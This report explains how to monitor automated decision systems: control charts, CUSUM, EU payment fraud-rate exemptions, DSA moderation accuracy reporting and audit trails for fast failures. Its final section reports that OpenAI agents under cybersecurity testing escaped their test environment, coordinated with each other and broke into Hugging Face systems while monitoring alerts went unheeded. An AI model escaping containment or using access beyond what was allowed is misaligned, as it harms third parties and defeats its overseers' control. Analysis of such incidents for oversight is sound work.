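With a normal rate p of 2% and n = 10,000 comments an hour, the standard deviation is 0.14 percentage points, so the limits are 1.58% and 2.42%. If nothing changes, the rate falls outside them about once every 370 hours, so there is a false alarm roughly every 15 days.

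A jump to 3% would almost certainly cross the upper limit within the hour. A rise to 2.2% is much harder to detect, because the limit is still 1.5 standard deviations above the new average. The rate crosses it in only about 7% of hours, so detection takes about 15 hours on average. What that delay costs depends on volume:

decisions made before an alarm = average delay × decisions per hour

Here the classifier makes about 150,000 decisions before anyone knows, and blocks about 300 more comments than usual. Even a much shorter delay can cover many decisions. Nirujan and colleagues describe an anti-phishing system whose monitoring software detected drift within 18 seconds. At the system's capacity of 2,300 requests a second, more than 41,000 would have gone through in that time.

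The formula for the limits assumes that normal variation comes only from chance. If the block rate is usually 1.8% at night and 2.2% in the evening, the chart will give several false alarms a week. Comparing each hour with the same hour in previous weeks mostly solves this. Very high volume can also make the chart too sensitive. At 10 million decisions an hour, the limits are only 0.013 percentage points either side of 2%, so a rise to 2.02% would usually set off an alarm, although it probably wouldn't matter. A review of 94 sources, *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), lists excessive sensitivity at large scale among the field's open problems. It helps to base the limits on how much the rate has actually varied from hour to hour, and to decide beforehand how small a change is worth investigating.

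### Adding up small changes

An ordinary control chart judges each hour separately, so it ignores the fact that several recent hours were all slightly high. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds these small differences together. After each hour, the software calculates

new sum = old sum + (rate − normal rate) ÷ standard deviation − k

and replaces any negative result with zero. It raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a limit, h. A second sum tracks falls in the rate. Subtracting the allowance k each hour stops chance variation from building up. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting k to half the shift that the chart should detect, because this gives the shortest delay for a given rate of false alarms. Common settings are k = 0.5 and h = 5.

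The hourly rates in this table are invented and average 2.2%.

| Hour | Block rate | Standard deviations above 2% | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.10% | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 2.31% | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 2.17% | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 2.05% | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 2.34% | 2.4 | 4.4 |
| 6 | 2.24% | 1.7 | 5.6 (alarm) |

No single hour reached 2.42%, so the ordinary chart would have given no alarm.

This CUSUM chart takes about 6 hours on average to detect a rise to 2.2%, or 60,000 decisions compared with 150,000 for the ordinary chart. It also gives fewer false alarms, one every 465 hours instead of every 370, according to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter. Organisations often run both charts because the ordinary one detects large changes slightly faster. It takes 2.0 hours on average to detect a shift of three standard deviations, compared with 2.6 for CUSUM.

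Raising h makes false alarms rarer but real alarms slower. The figures below come from a standard approximation, with k = 0.5.

| Alarm limit h | Average time between false alarms | Average delay in detecting a rise to 2.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 days | 5 hours |
| 5 | 19 days | 6 hours |
| 6 | 54 days | 7 hours |
| 7 | 146 days | 8 hours |

Each step adds about an hour of delay but multiplies the time between false alarms by about 2.7. That is worthwhile if each alarm takes an engineer half a day to investigate, but not if an hour's delay could be dangerous. A better formula would not remove this trade-off, because CUSUM already comes close to the shortest worst-case delay possible for a given rate of false alarms. The statistician Gary Lorden showed this in 1971, and *Beyond boundaries* (2024) describes his work.

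### Payment checks that depend on the fraud rate

When a control chart raises an alarm, people still have to decide what to do about it. EU payment rules instead set in advance what follows from a measured rate. The rules normally require strong customer authentication for online payments, so customers must prove their identity in two ways, such as with a password and a code sent to their phone. This deters fraud but makes some customers abandon their purchases.

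*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2017) lets a payment provider skip strong customer authentication for payments that its software rates as low-risk. Under the chapter *Exemptions from Strong Customer Authentication*, the provider's fraud rate must be no higher than a reference rate, the payment must be below a maximum amount, and a real-time check must have found no warning signs. The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2017) sets the reference rates.

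| Largest payment exempted | Reference fraud rate, cards | Reference fraud rate, credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

A provider with a card fraud rate of 0.05% can skip authentication for low-risk card payments of up to €250. At 0.1% the limit is €100, and above 0.13% the provider does not qualify for the exemption. The fraud rate is the value of fraudulent remote payments divided by the value of all remote payments, including authenticated ones. Fraudulent payments count even if the provider recovered the money.

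The EBA, the EU's banking authority, says that providers calculate the rate over a rolling 90 days, and that it must already be below the reference rate when they start using the exemption. Each provider relies on its own rate, regardless of the rates of other providers involved in a payment.

This seems a sensible way to regulate decisions that nobody can check individually. The regulator doesn't have to understand the provider's software, and the provider loses something valuable if the software gets worse. But a 90-day average reacts slowly. If a provider's fraud rate jumped from a steady 0.05% to 0.08%, the average would take 30 days to reach 0.06%, even if the provider learned of every fraud immediately. A provider handling 100,000 payments a day would process 3 million in that time. The provider therefore needs a faster chart of its own, with the legal limit as a backstop.

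The combined rate can also hide a problem in the exempted payments. Suppose customers authenticate 80% of payments by value, with a fraud rate of 0.02%, and the provider exempts the other 20%, with a fraud rate of 0.2%. The overall rate is 0.056%, so the provider still qualifies for the €250 limit. Yet fraud is ten times as common among the payments its software chose to exempt. A provider that calculated the two rates separately would notice this. The fraud rate also leaves out genuine payments that the provider refused, so a provider could keep its rate low by turning away honest customers.

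### Changes that a steady rate can hide

Opposite errors can cancel out in a chart of block rates. If the comment classifier blocks 200 comments an hour and 180 of those blocks are correct, its precision is 90%. Suppose an update makes it miss 60 violations it used to catch and block 60 more harmless comments. It still blocks 200 an hour, so the chart stays flat while precision falls to 60%. Successful appeals would probably increase, since four times as many comments are wrongly blocked, but only a labelled random sample would measure both kinds of error.

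Harm to a small group can also be hard to see in the overall rate. If 1% of comments are in a particular language and the block rate for that language rises from 2% to 12%, the overall rate rises only to 2.1%. The ordinary chart would take about 78 hours on average to detect this, while a separate chart for the language would usually detect it in the first hour. But a platform that ran 100 separate charts, each with a false alarm every 370 hours, would get about 45 false alarms a week. With CUSUM charts, it could offset this increase by raising h by 4.6, which would add about five hours to the delay in the earlier example.

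Delayed outcomes require a different remedy. Suppose a lender's software approves 1,000 loans a day, and the lender counts a loan as bad if the borrower defaults within a year. If the software starts approving the wrong people today, the lender will make about 365,000 more loans before it has full results for today's. Missed first payments provide an earlier warning, but they miss borrowers who get into trouble later. Naveed and colleagues' review identifies the reliability of such proxies as an open problem. The lender can at least check whether missed first payments predicted the eventual default rate in past years.

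Problems are hardest to detect when a system affects the data that people use to judge it. When fraud software blocks a payment, nobody finds out whether the payment would have been fraudulent. If the software becomes too strict, recorded fraud falls and the software appears to have improved. If engineers then retrain it on the payments it allowed, the data will contain none of its false positives. A provider can get the missing evidence by letting through a small random share of the payments the software would have blocked, say one in 200 of those under €20, and accepting some fraud. A platform could not responsibly do the same with suspected threats of violence, but people could review a sample of what it blocked.

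Staff can also hide a change by updating the chart's baseline. If they recalculate it from the last 30 days and the block rate rises by 0.002 percentage points a day, the rate will stay only about 0.03 points above the baseline. After a year it will have risen from 2% to 2.73%, probably without an unusual number of alarms. The US single-share trading halt misses slow falls for the same reason. A second chart with a fixed baseline would catch the trend.

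### Alerts and the work they create

Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, surveyed 91 people who work on machine learning systems. Of these, 77% monitored their systems in operation. About three quarters of those who monitored had encountered problems, compared with about half of those who didn't. This difference may only mean that people who don't look for problems find fewer.

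Respondents complained about false alarms and the difficulty of setting alert thresholds. Too many false alarms lead to alert fatigue, much like the approval fatigue from coding agents' requests. At 20 minutes each, investigating the 45 weekly false alarms in the earlier example would take 15 hours a week. If a real fault occurred once every two months, it would be one alarm among almost 400.

For 40% of the respondents, finding and fixing a problem took between three days and more than a week. Most of them worked in teams of ten people or fewer, and the researchers recruited many through LinkedIn, so large platforms may well be faster. But a system that makes 10,000 decisions an hour makes 720,000 in three days. In the example, replacing an ordinary chart with CUSUM saves nine hours of that time. A team that takes days to repair a fault would gain more by working out how to limit the damage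 in the meantime.

Finding the cause of a change often takes longer than detecting it. Naveed and colleagues' review found that software does most of the detecting and alerting, but people still do much of the work to configure monitors and investigate faults. The review's sources most often reported difficulty tracing a fault to the right component, followed by gaps in skills and unclear responsibility. Nirujan and colleagues note that statistical tests can reveal a change without explaining it. They describe a method that uses a diagram of causes and effects to trace a change to its likely source. This could help engineers tell a broken data feed from a seasonal change before they retrain a model unnecessarily.

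There is little evidence about which monitoring tools work in practice. Of the 78 sources in Naveed and colleagues' review that presented a tool or method, 45, mostly vendors' websites, offered no formal evaluation, and only nine reported a test in live operation. The mathematics of control charts is well established, but it can't be used to predict whether a company's staff will respond to an alarm at night.

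A company can prepare for that by assigning each alarm to a named person and writing down what happens while that person investigates. After a software update, the safest interim step may be to restore the previous version. If the block rate has jumped for no known reason, the platform could send new blocks to reviewers until their queue is full, or raise the threshold temporarily. It can also set two alarm limits, a low one that adds an entry to the next morning's list and a high one that wakes somebody up. Combining alerts from the same fault would reduce the load further, since one broken data feed can trigger alerts on dozens of charts at once.

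## Quality checks and published accuracy figures in content moderation

The number of posts a platform removes doesn't show how many removals were correct. Davy, in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, calls such counts operational metrics. Evaluation metrics, such as precision and recall, require a person to judge whether decisions followed the platform's rules. Platforms have used evaluation metrics internally for years and are now starting to publish some of them.

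### Checking reviewers and software

In a blind second review, a second person judges a post without seeing the first decision, so that it doesn't influence them. Meta labels posts again to estimate the precision of its enforcement, including its human reviewers' decisions. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that people examine samples of the content Meta acted on and decide whether each item broke the rules. Two people may label the same item, and if they disagree, a third decides. The measure covers most, but not all, of Meta's enforcement actions on Facebook and Instagram.

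Meta first published results in December 2025. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts precision at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was a mistake. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram by the end of June 2026.

Meta also says that it wrongly removed fewer than one in every 1,000 pieces of content produced. This rate is much lower than one in ten only because it counts all the posts that nobody would have considered removing. Meta's users produce hundreds of billions of pieces of content a quarter. If they produced 200 billion, a rate of one in 1,000 would mean 200 million mistakes.

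A quarterly average can also hide a short failure. Meta disclosed in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that a bug had more than doubled the number of false positives for a very brief period in late 2025. If the number had doubled for two days, the quarter's total would have risen by only about 2%.

Platforms can check individual reviewers by mixing test items with known answers into their queues. The results show how often a reviewer misses violations and how often they flag harmless posts. Auditors need both rates to correct their estimates for reviewer errors. But a score of 45 out of 50 has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so a short test can't distinguish a good reviewer from an average one. Test items also tend to be clear cases because staff have to agree on the answers beforehand, and scores may therefore be higher than reviewers' accuracy on real posts.

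Where nobody knows the right answer, a platform can measure how often reviewers agree. Suppose two reviewers judge the same 100 posts. Both flag 5, each flags another 5 that the other passes, and both pass the remaining 85. They agree on 90% of the posts, but most of that agreement is about posts that are obviously harmless. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

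kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two reviewers who each flag 10% of posts would agree by chance on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 82%, of them. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Even a high kappa doesn't prove that the reviewers are right, since they may have learned the same mistake in training.

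### Prevalence

Prevalence is the share of all content views that go to violating content. Platforms estimate it by sampling views, so a post that a million people see is a million times as likely to enter the sample as a post that one person sees. If 1% of posts break the rules and the platform removes each of them after 10 views, while other posts get 1,000 views each, prevalence is about 0.01%.

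This makes prevalence a good measure of what users are exposed to, but a poor measure of how well the classifier works. It also depends on what people post and which posts the platform recommends. The prevalence of violent and graphic content rose by 0.05 percentage points between late 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, which Meta attributes to world events.

The way prevalence is measured can also change. On Instagram, the estimated prevalence of nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta attributed the rise to better training and working methods for reviewers, which changed how they labelled the samples. The apparent increase of about half may therefore not reflect any change in what users saw.

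In the first half of 2026, the prevalence of the same type of content on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. Meta credits its use of large language models to close gaps in enforcement. The improvement may be real, but Meta had announced in March that its next reports would also use AI tools to measure prevalence. If similar models remove posts and measure what remains, any violation they don't recognise will stay up and be counted as harmless. Meta could show whether the fall is real by publishing an estimate from a sample labelled only by people.

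### Why appeals do not measure accuracy

In one quarter in late 2024, Meta took 66.6 million enforcement actions against nudity and sexual activity, roughly twice as many as in the quarter before. Davy considers whether the increase came from users posting more violations, Meta getting better at finding them, or Meta removing more harmless posts.

The number of appeals stayed level, but the number that succeeded more than doubled. Davy concludes that at least some of the additional removals were unjustified, which seems right. How much worse the system appears to have become depends on the measure used. The success rate of appeals more than doubled, but successful appeals as a share of removals may hardly have changed, because removals had doubled as well.

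Neither the share of appeals that succeed nor the share of removals reversed on appeal is the error rate, because most people don't appeal and those who do are not a random sample. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly. If 10% of the users whose posts it wrongly removed appeal, and 1% of the others do, it receives 19 appeals. If it judges them all correctly, 10 succeed. The success rate is then 53%, and successful appeals are 1% of removals, while the true error rate is 10%. If a simpler form raises the share of rule-breaking users who appeal from 1% to 5%, the success rate falls to 18%, although the removals are the same.

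The EU-wide figures also cover only decisions that users contested. Pingen (2026), in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, reports that users contested 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' internal systems in two years, and that platforms reversed about 30%. In the same period, independent dispute settlement bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases, about one for every 90,000 decisions contested internally, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved. The people who took a dispute that far probably had unusually strong cases or an unusual amount to lose, so the 52% is almost no guide to ordinary decisions.

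Appeals are still valuable as a remedy, and the DSA gives users a right to have their complaints handled under the supervision of qualified staff. Appeals can also uncover some false negatives, because a person who reported illegal content can complain if the platform leaves it up, but this works only for content that somebody has noticed and reported.

### What EU law requires platforms to publish

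The EU's Digital Services Act requires online services to report indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report every six months and break these indicators down by official EU language. At first, reports varied widely in format and categories. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced common templates, which the largest platforms first used for the second half of 2025.

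Platforms use the template to report accuracy, precision and recall, with separate rows for each classifier or other moderation system. They must explain how they calculated the figures and, where possible, how errors vary between groups, such as demographic categories. They must also give a measure of users' exposure to violating content, such as prevalence. Where applicable, they must estimate how many views such content gets before they act on it. Information about human reviewers' accuracy is optional.

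The main weakness is that the template doesn't specify which set of posts the figures should describe. It calls for recall for "automatically removed content", but nobody can calculate recall from removed posts alone. A platform has to choose a wider set, such as all posts, posts users reported, or posts another program flagged. These choices can give very different results.

The platform's accuracy figures for each language also exclude videos that break the rules only through their images.

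### What eight platforms reported

Trujillo and colleagues compared the eight platforms' first harmonised reports with 630.27 million entries, called statements of reasons, from the EU's public database. The first three columns of figures below are the platforms' own overall results for automated moderation.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
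| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | Up to about 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | Up to about 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | About 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | About 74% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Impossible |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | About 96% |
| X | 98.84% | 99.80% | 98.65% | About 75% |
| YouTube (user content) | 98.92% | 86.35% | 0.15% | About 1.1% |
| YouTube (ads) | 97.70% | 96.27% | 99.96% | About 59% |

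The last column is a calculation from the other three. If they all describe the same set of items, then

share of violations = (1 − accuracy) ÷ (1 + recall ÷ precision − 2 × recall)

The formula works because every error is either a missed violation or a wrongful action. Recall gives the missed violations, precision gives the wrongful actions, and accuracy gives their total.

Violations would make up about 1.1% of user content on YouTube (0.0108 ÷ 0.9987), or about 10,800 of every million items. The software would correctly remove 16 of them, miss the rest, and wrongly remove about 3 harmless items. A system that removed nothing would be 98.92% accurate, the same as YouTube's to two decimal places.

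YouTube's software is unlikely to perform this badly. YouTube reported taking 29.95 million actions against user content on its own initiative. If software took them all, at a rate of 19 per million items, it must have examined about 1.6 trillion items in six months, or more than 3,000 for each of the 479 million monthly users that YouTube reported in the EU. The recall figure may count only violations that software removed without any human involvement, or the three figures may describe different sets of items. YouTube also gave ranges where the template asked for averages, which adds to the uncertainty.

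Facebook's figures of 100% for accuracy and 52% for recall can both be true. Suppose that 5,000 of a million posts break the rules. If the software removes 2,600 of them and misses 2,400, its recall is 52%. If it also removes about 108 harmless posts, its accuracy across all million posts is 99.75%, which rounds to 100%.

TikTok's figures imply a test set in which about 96% of items are violations. That can't be true of all TikTok videos, so the company probably tested its software on items that had already been flagged. A program that removed everything in such a set would have 96% precision, 100% recall and 96% accuracy, compared with the 91.8% accuracy that TikTok reported. TikTok's recall of 93.8% therefore doesn't mean that its software finds 93.8% of the violations on the site.

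Snapchat reported 94% precision, 95% recall and 84% accuracy, which can't all describe the same set of decisions. With that precision and recall, accuracy would be at least about 89%, even allowing for rounding. The company may have averaged results from several systems or countries, which can produce such a combination even if every individual result is correct.

A regulator therefore can't rank the platforms by these numbers without rewarding platforms for choosing an easy test set. Facebook's recall of 52% is much lower than TikTok's 93.8%, but Facebook may have used a harder test set that included violations nobody had flagged.

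Even Meta's own precision figures differ. Its EU reports for the second half of 2025 give 96% for Facebook and 97% for Instagram, while its global estimates for the third quarter are just over 90% and just over 87%. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because the EU template covers automated systems and the global estimates also include decisions by human reviewers. But someone who read only the EU report would think that about three in every 100 Instagram removals were mistaken, when the global estimate implies almost 13.

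Few platforms provided the breakdown by language. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official languages, LinkedIn 22 and X only seven. (Elsewhere in the paper, Trujillo and colleagues list LinkedIn among the platforms that reported by country.) Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead, and Pinterest gave neither. Snapchat said it doesn't generally track the language of content. Figures by country are a poor substitute, because a classifier that is bad at Hungarian, for example, will also make mistakes on Hungarian posts in Romania and Slovakia, where the national average may hide them.

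### Mismatches with the public database

Each platform's report and its entries in the EU database should describe the same actions. Trujillo and colleagues compared the number of actions in the two sources that platforms took on their own initiative under their terms and conditions.

| Platform | Actions in its report | Actions in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Pinterest | 184.34 million | 168.57 million |
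| Facebook | 171.81 million | 183.87 million |
| Instagram | 55.92 million | 53.09 million |
| YouTube (user content) | 29.95 million | 0.17 million |
| X | 20.87 million | None |
| Snapchat | 19.79 million | 0.69 million |
| LinkedIn | 4.01 million | 0.15 million |

YouTube's report contains about 176 times as many actions as its database entries, a far larger gap than the few per cent that timing or counting rules could explain. Snapchat has the opposite mismatch for actions that followed a notice of illegal content, with about 1.76 million in the database and 2,961 in its report.

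The database and the platforms' own reports also differ on how much people were involved. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but did not mark a single database entry as fully automated. X marked practically all of its entries as decisions made without automation and on the same day the content appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible. They scored the quality of X's database entries at 1 out of 5 and its report at 4.67, and suggest that separate teams may prepare the two.

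Late entries make the database less useful for spotting a sudden change. Platforms must submit entries "without undue delay", but the median delay was 17.6 days for TikTok and 30.9 days for X.

Earlier reports also had inconsistent totals. Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn (2025), in *From Reports to Reality*, examined Instagram's first four reports under the DSA, which came before the common templates. In the first report, the categories of removed content added up to 71.4 million fewer items than the total of 76.3 million. Much of the difference may have been spam, which Instagram did not list separately until the second report. By the fourth report, the gap had shrunk to about 148,000.

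Even if the totals matched, outsiders couldn't judge whether the platform was right to remove a post, because the database records each action but not the post itself. Tessa, Amram and colleagues (2025) therefore propose two checks in *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation*. The first compares a platform's report with its database entries, which tests only whether the company's accounts agree. The second compares the entries with the original content and internal records, which regulators and approved researchers can request under Article 40 of the DSA. They suggest using AI to classify the large volume of content. That would save work, but people would still have to label a random sample.

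### The Commission's response

When the first harmonised reports appeared, the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) said that matching categories would allow large-scale checks of reports against the database. Trujillo and colleagues have since shown that such checks work and that platforms often fail them. They recommend that software validate each report before publication, and that the Commission define terms such as "solely automated" more precisely. Validation could catch a missing language or an impossible combination of figures like Snapchat's, but it could not catch a correctly formatted figure that a platform calculated on easy cases.

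The formal proceedings that Tessa and colleagues describe concern other duties. The Commission's case against X includes its handling of notices and researchers' access to data, the case against TikTok concerns a rewards programme launched without a proper risk assessment, and the case against Meta concerns designs that may exploit children. All began before the templates took effect, so their focus on other duties is not evidence that the Commission has accepted the accuracy figures.

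In August 2026, most of the largest platforms published their reports for the first half of the year, according to the list in the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. WhatsApp Channels appears on the list for the first time. The Commission now has a second set of figures to compare, and a large change in a platform's implied share of violations would be a reason to ask whether the platform had changed its method.

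The DSA also requires the largest platforms to have an independent audit at least once a year. An auditor with access to the posts could draw a new sample and recalculate precision, which would be a much stronger check than comparing two documents from the same company. Davy found that the first audit reports did not really address how to measure whether moderation works.

### Posts with no single right answer

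Critics have asked for better accuracy measures since at least 2019. That year, a group of independent experts commissioned by Facebook called on the company to publish precision and recall for both human and automated decisions. The group also wanted Facebook to publish reversal rates, but said they "should not stand in as the sole public metric of accuracy". Facebook gave a non-committal reply, arguing that ambiguous cases would complicate measures such as precision and recall. Davy points out that the company was already using these measures internally.

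Davy calls the accuracy information platforms have so far published under the DSA essentially meaningless. That is too harsh for Facebook's recall of 52%, which shows a weakness that its accuracy figure does not, but it is fair for figures when nobody can identify the set they were measured on. Davy would like the largest platforms to include evaluation metrics in their annual risk assessments, where they already claim that their moderation is effective. This would not require new legislation.

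Facebook's objection has some force, because whether a joke is harassment can depend on who tells it and to whom, and two careful reviewers may disagree. Instagram's measured prevalence jumped after Meta retrained its reviewers, which shows how much a result can depend on the people who label the sample.

A platform can still publish accuracy figures when its reviewers disagree about some removals. Suppose two reviewers independently check a random sample of 1,000 removals. Both consider 900 justified and 40 unjustified, and they disagree about the other 60. Precision is 90% if all the disputed removals count as mistakes and 96% if none do. A third reviewer could settle the disputes and produce a single figure, but readers would not know how much of it depended on that person's opinion. The platform could instead publish both ends of the range with the rules its reviewers applied, and it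 should restore the 40 posts that both reviewers thought were wrongly removed.

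## Records for reconstructing fast decisions afterwards

An audit trail is a set of time-stamped records from which investigators can reconstruct a decision and its causes. They need one to find out why a bank's software held one customer's payment, or why several relays tripped one after another, because a precision figure does not show the causes of individual decisions. Usually nobody was watching when the software acted, so anything it did not record may be lost for good.

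### What a record has to contain

Suppose a bank's software holds a £5,000 payment as suspected fraud, and the customer complains three months later. A useful record would contain at least the following items, shown here with invented values.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Inputs as the software received them | £5,000 to a new payee; customer's largest previous payment: £0 |
| Version of the model and rules | Model 4.2, rule set 118 |
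| Output | Fraud score of 0.83 |
| Threshold in force | 0.80 |
| Action | Payment held, text message sent |
| Times | Received 14:03:22.418, decided 14:03:22.431, held 14:03:22.460 |
| Human intervention | Reviewer 27 opened the case at 16:10 and released the payment at 16:12 |

The inputs are the easiest item to record incorrectly. In this example, the customer's payment history failed to load, and the software treated the missing number as zero. If the bank had stored only the customer's account number, an investigator who looked up the history three months later would have found large previous payments and been unable to make sense of the score. Similarly, if Citigroup's records had shown the correct price instead of the substituted −1, an investigator could not have used them to find out why the trader saw the expected total.

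The record needs to include the threshold used for the decision, because it may have changed since. If a bank blocked a payment that scored 0.83 and later raised its threshold to 0.85, a reviewer who saw only the score and the current threshold would think the payment should have gone through. The system's output and the resulting action also need separate entries, since a relay can send a trip signal to a breaker that jams.

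When a person intervenes, it helps to record what they could see and how long they looked at it. An approval one second after the case opened is weak evidence of a review. The bank should also keep at least a short record of the payments it allowed, because a log of held payments contains none of the frauds the software missed.

### When two clocks disagree

Investigators of a fast failure usually need to know which event came first, and the records often come from different machines. Suppose firm A sells a large block of shares, and firm B reacts four milliseconds later by withdrawing its offers to buy. If A's clock is accurate and B's is ten milliseconds behind, the combined records will show B withdrawing six milliseconds before A's sale.

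| Event | True time | Recorded time |
|---|---|---|
| A sells | 10:00:00.000 | 10:00:00.000 |
| B withdraws its offers | 10:00:00.004 | 09:59:59.994 |

According to the records, B withdrew six milliseconds before A sold. An investigator might wrongly conclude that A sold because buyers were withdrawing, when A's sale caused them to withdraw.

If two events are timed by different clocks, each accurate to within e, their order is certain only when the recorded times differ by more than 2 × e, because the clocks can be wrong in opposite directions. Regulators have set very different values of e.

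| Who keeps the clock | Permitted error | Recorded gap needed to be sure of the order |
|---|---|---|
| High-frequency traders and the fastest exchanges (EU standard of 2018) | 100 microseconds | 0.2 milliseconds |
| Owners of grid disturbance recorders (North America) | 2 milliseconds | 4 milliseconds |
| Brokers (US) | 50 milliseconds | 100 milliseconds |

The EU limit on clock error comes from *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/574*, which took effect in January 2018. Clocks at exchanges with slower systems could be up to one millisecond out, according to A-Team Insight, a trade publication. WatersTechnology's *ESMA's 'Final Countdown' to MiFID 2 Targets Time Synch, Data Disaggregation* explains that one purpose of the rule was to let a firm confirm exactly when it had made a trade and whether a better price was available at that moment. A European Commission regulation of June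 2025 repeals the 2017 regulation and sets new rules for clocks.

The US limit is loose for automated trading, because a program that sends an order every millisecond sends 100 orders in 100 milliseconds. The grid limit is tighter than necessary for most relays, which take tens of milliseconds to act.

Investigators can sometimes work out the order of events without accurate clocks. If B's log includes the identification number of A's trade, B must have acted after A, whatever the time stamps. This works only when one system's log refers to the other's event. Even then, the order doesn't prove that one event caused the other, since B might have withdrawn for an unrelated reason.

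The way an instrument measures can also make it unclear which event came first. In the Iberian blackout, a line near Badajoz tripped at 12:33:16.460, when the recorded grid voltage was 435.4 kV. The expert panel warned that this reading, which seems high enough to explain the trip, might already include the trip's effect, according to the trade magazine Modern Power Systems. The reading came from a phasor measurement unit, which measures the grid many times a second against a precise common clock. Such a unit calculates each value from a short stretch of the electrical wave. If the stretch lasts 40 milliseconds and the unit stamps the reading with the time of the stretch's midpoint, a reading stamped 10 milliseconds before a trip includes 10 milliseconds of voltage from after it.

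### The 2010 crash and the Consolidated Audit Trail

The worst of the 6 May 2010 flash crash lasted less than an hour, but the SEC and the CFTC published their joint findings almost five months later, on 30 September. No single database held all the orders, so their staff had to collect records from many exchanges and firms and align the time stamps.

In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body to build a database called the Consolidated Audit Trail. It tracks each order for US-listed shares and options from the broker who receives it, through every change and every firm that handles it, to the trade or cancellation. Investigators of another flash crash could start with one set of linked records.

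Exchanges and brokers have fought over who should pay for the Consolidated Audit Trail. In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's funding arrangement, partly because it let the exchanges pass the entire cost on to brokers. Critics also object that a central database linking trades to named people would be a valuable target for hackers. In February 2025 the SEC allowed brokers to stop reporting most customers' names, addresses and years of birth. This seems sensible, because a coded identifier still connects one customer's orders across several brokers. To explain a crash, investigators mostly need to know which orders belong together, and they can ask the broker for a name if necessary.

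### The Iberian inquiry

ENTSO-E's panel began work on 12 May 2025, two weeks after the blackout. It published a factual report on 3 October and its analysis of the causes on 20 March 2026, according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026). The panel took a little over ten months to explain a collapse that lasted about a minute and a half. heise online's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal followed unusual fluctuations* reports that the factual report alone drew on over 300 gigabytes of data and the work of more than 75 experts.

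The first obstacle to investigating the Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 was getting the records. Red Eléctrica told ENTSO-E that Spanish distribution companies and generators were reluctant to share data, citing confidentiality. ENTSO-E then asked the Spanish minister for help and promised to use the data only for the investigation (*Data Collection for the investigation of the 28 April 2025 Iberian Blackout* (2025)). Modern Power Systems reports that the investigation panel received the data from Portugal and France on time but was still missing some from Spain when it wrote its October report. Klaus Kaschnitz, who co-led the panel, complained particularly about power producers, according to ECO News' *The Iberian blackout was the worst in Europe* (2025).

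Other records had never existed or were not precise enough. According to the final report, as quoted by WattClarity, the panel could not establish the exact order of many events because the clocks did not agree closely enough. The panel also had to estimate how much generation had disconnected in parts of the grid that operators could not observe. According to Digital Substation, there were too few phasor measurement units to reconstruct the earlier oscillations fully.

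The panel had one good way to find gaps in the records, because the frequency of the whole grid responds to every loss of generation, recorded or not. The known disconnections between 12:33:17 and 12:33:18 added up to about 930 MW, but the frequency changed as if the grid had lost more than 1,100 MW, so at least 170 MW of lost generation was probably missing from the records.

The panel recommended more high-resolution monitors and a standard procedure for saving a model of the grid's condition immediately after a major event. Power Magazine reports that the panel also wants a permanent framework for sharing data, so that investigators don't have to negotiate legal access each time, and regular drills in which companies show that they can deliver standardised data within 24 hours. The drills may be the most useful part, because a power plant with no working recorder would find that out before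 the next blackout.

### OpenAI's agents in July 2026

In July 2026, software agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills escaped their isolated test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI did not link it to its own agents until 20 July.

OpenAI's monitoring software had already raised an alert about the agents' activity on 27 June, but staff investigated and decided that they did not need to stop the test. After another alert on 5 July, they took a compromised server offline. Incident managers did not realise at the time how much it mattered that the agents had been communicating with each other, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

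Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. A further alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to a set of stolen Hugging Face credentials. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack and had found the address of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. The companies made the connection by matching details in their records. Better logs at OpenAI might not have helped much, because its staff had already seen important evidence without recognising what it meant.

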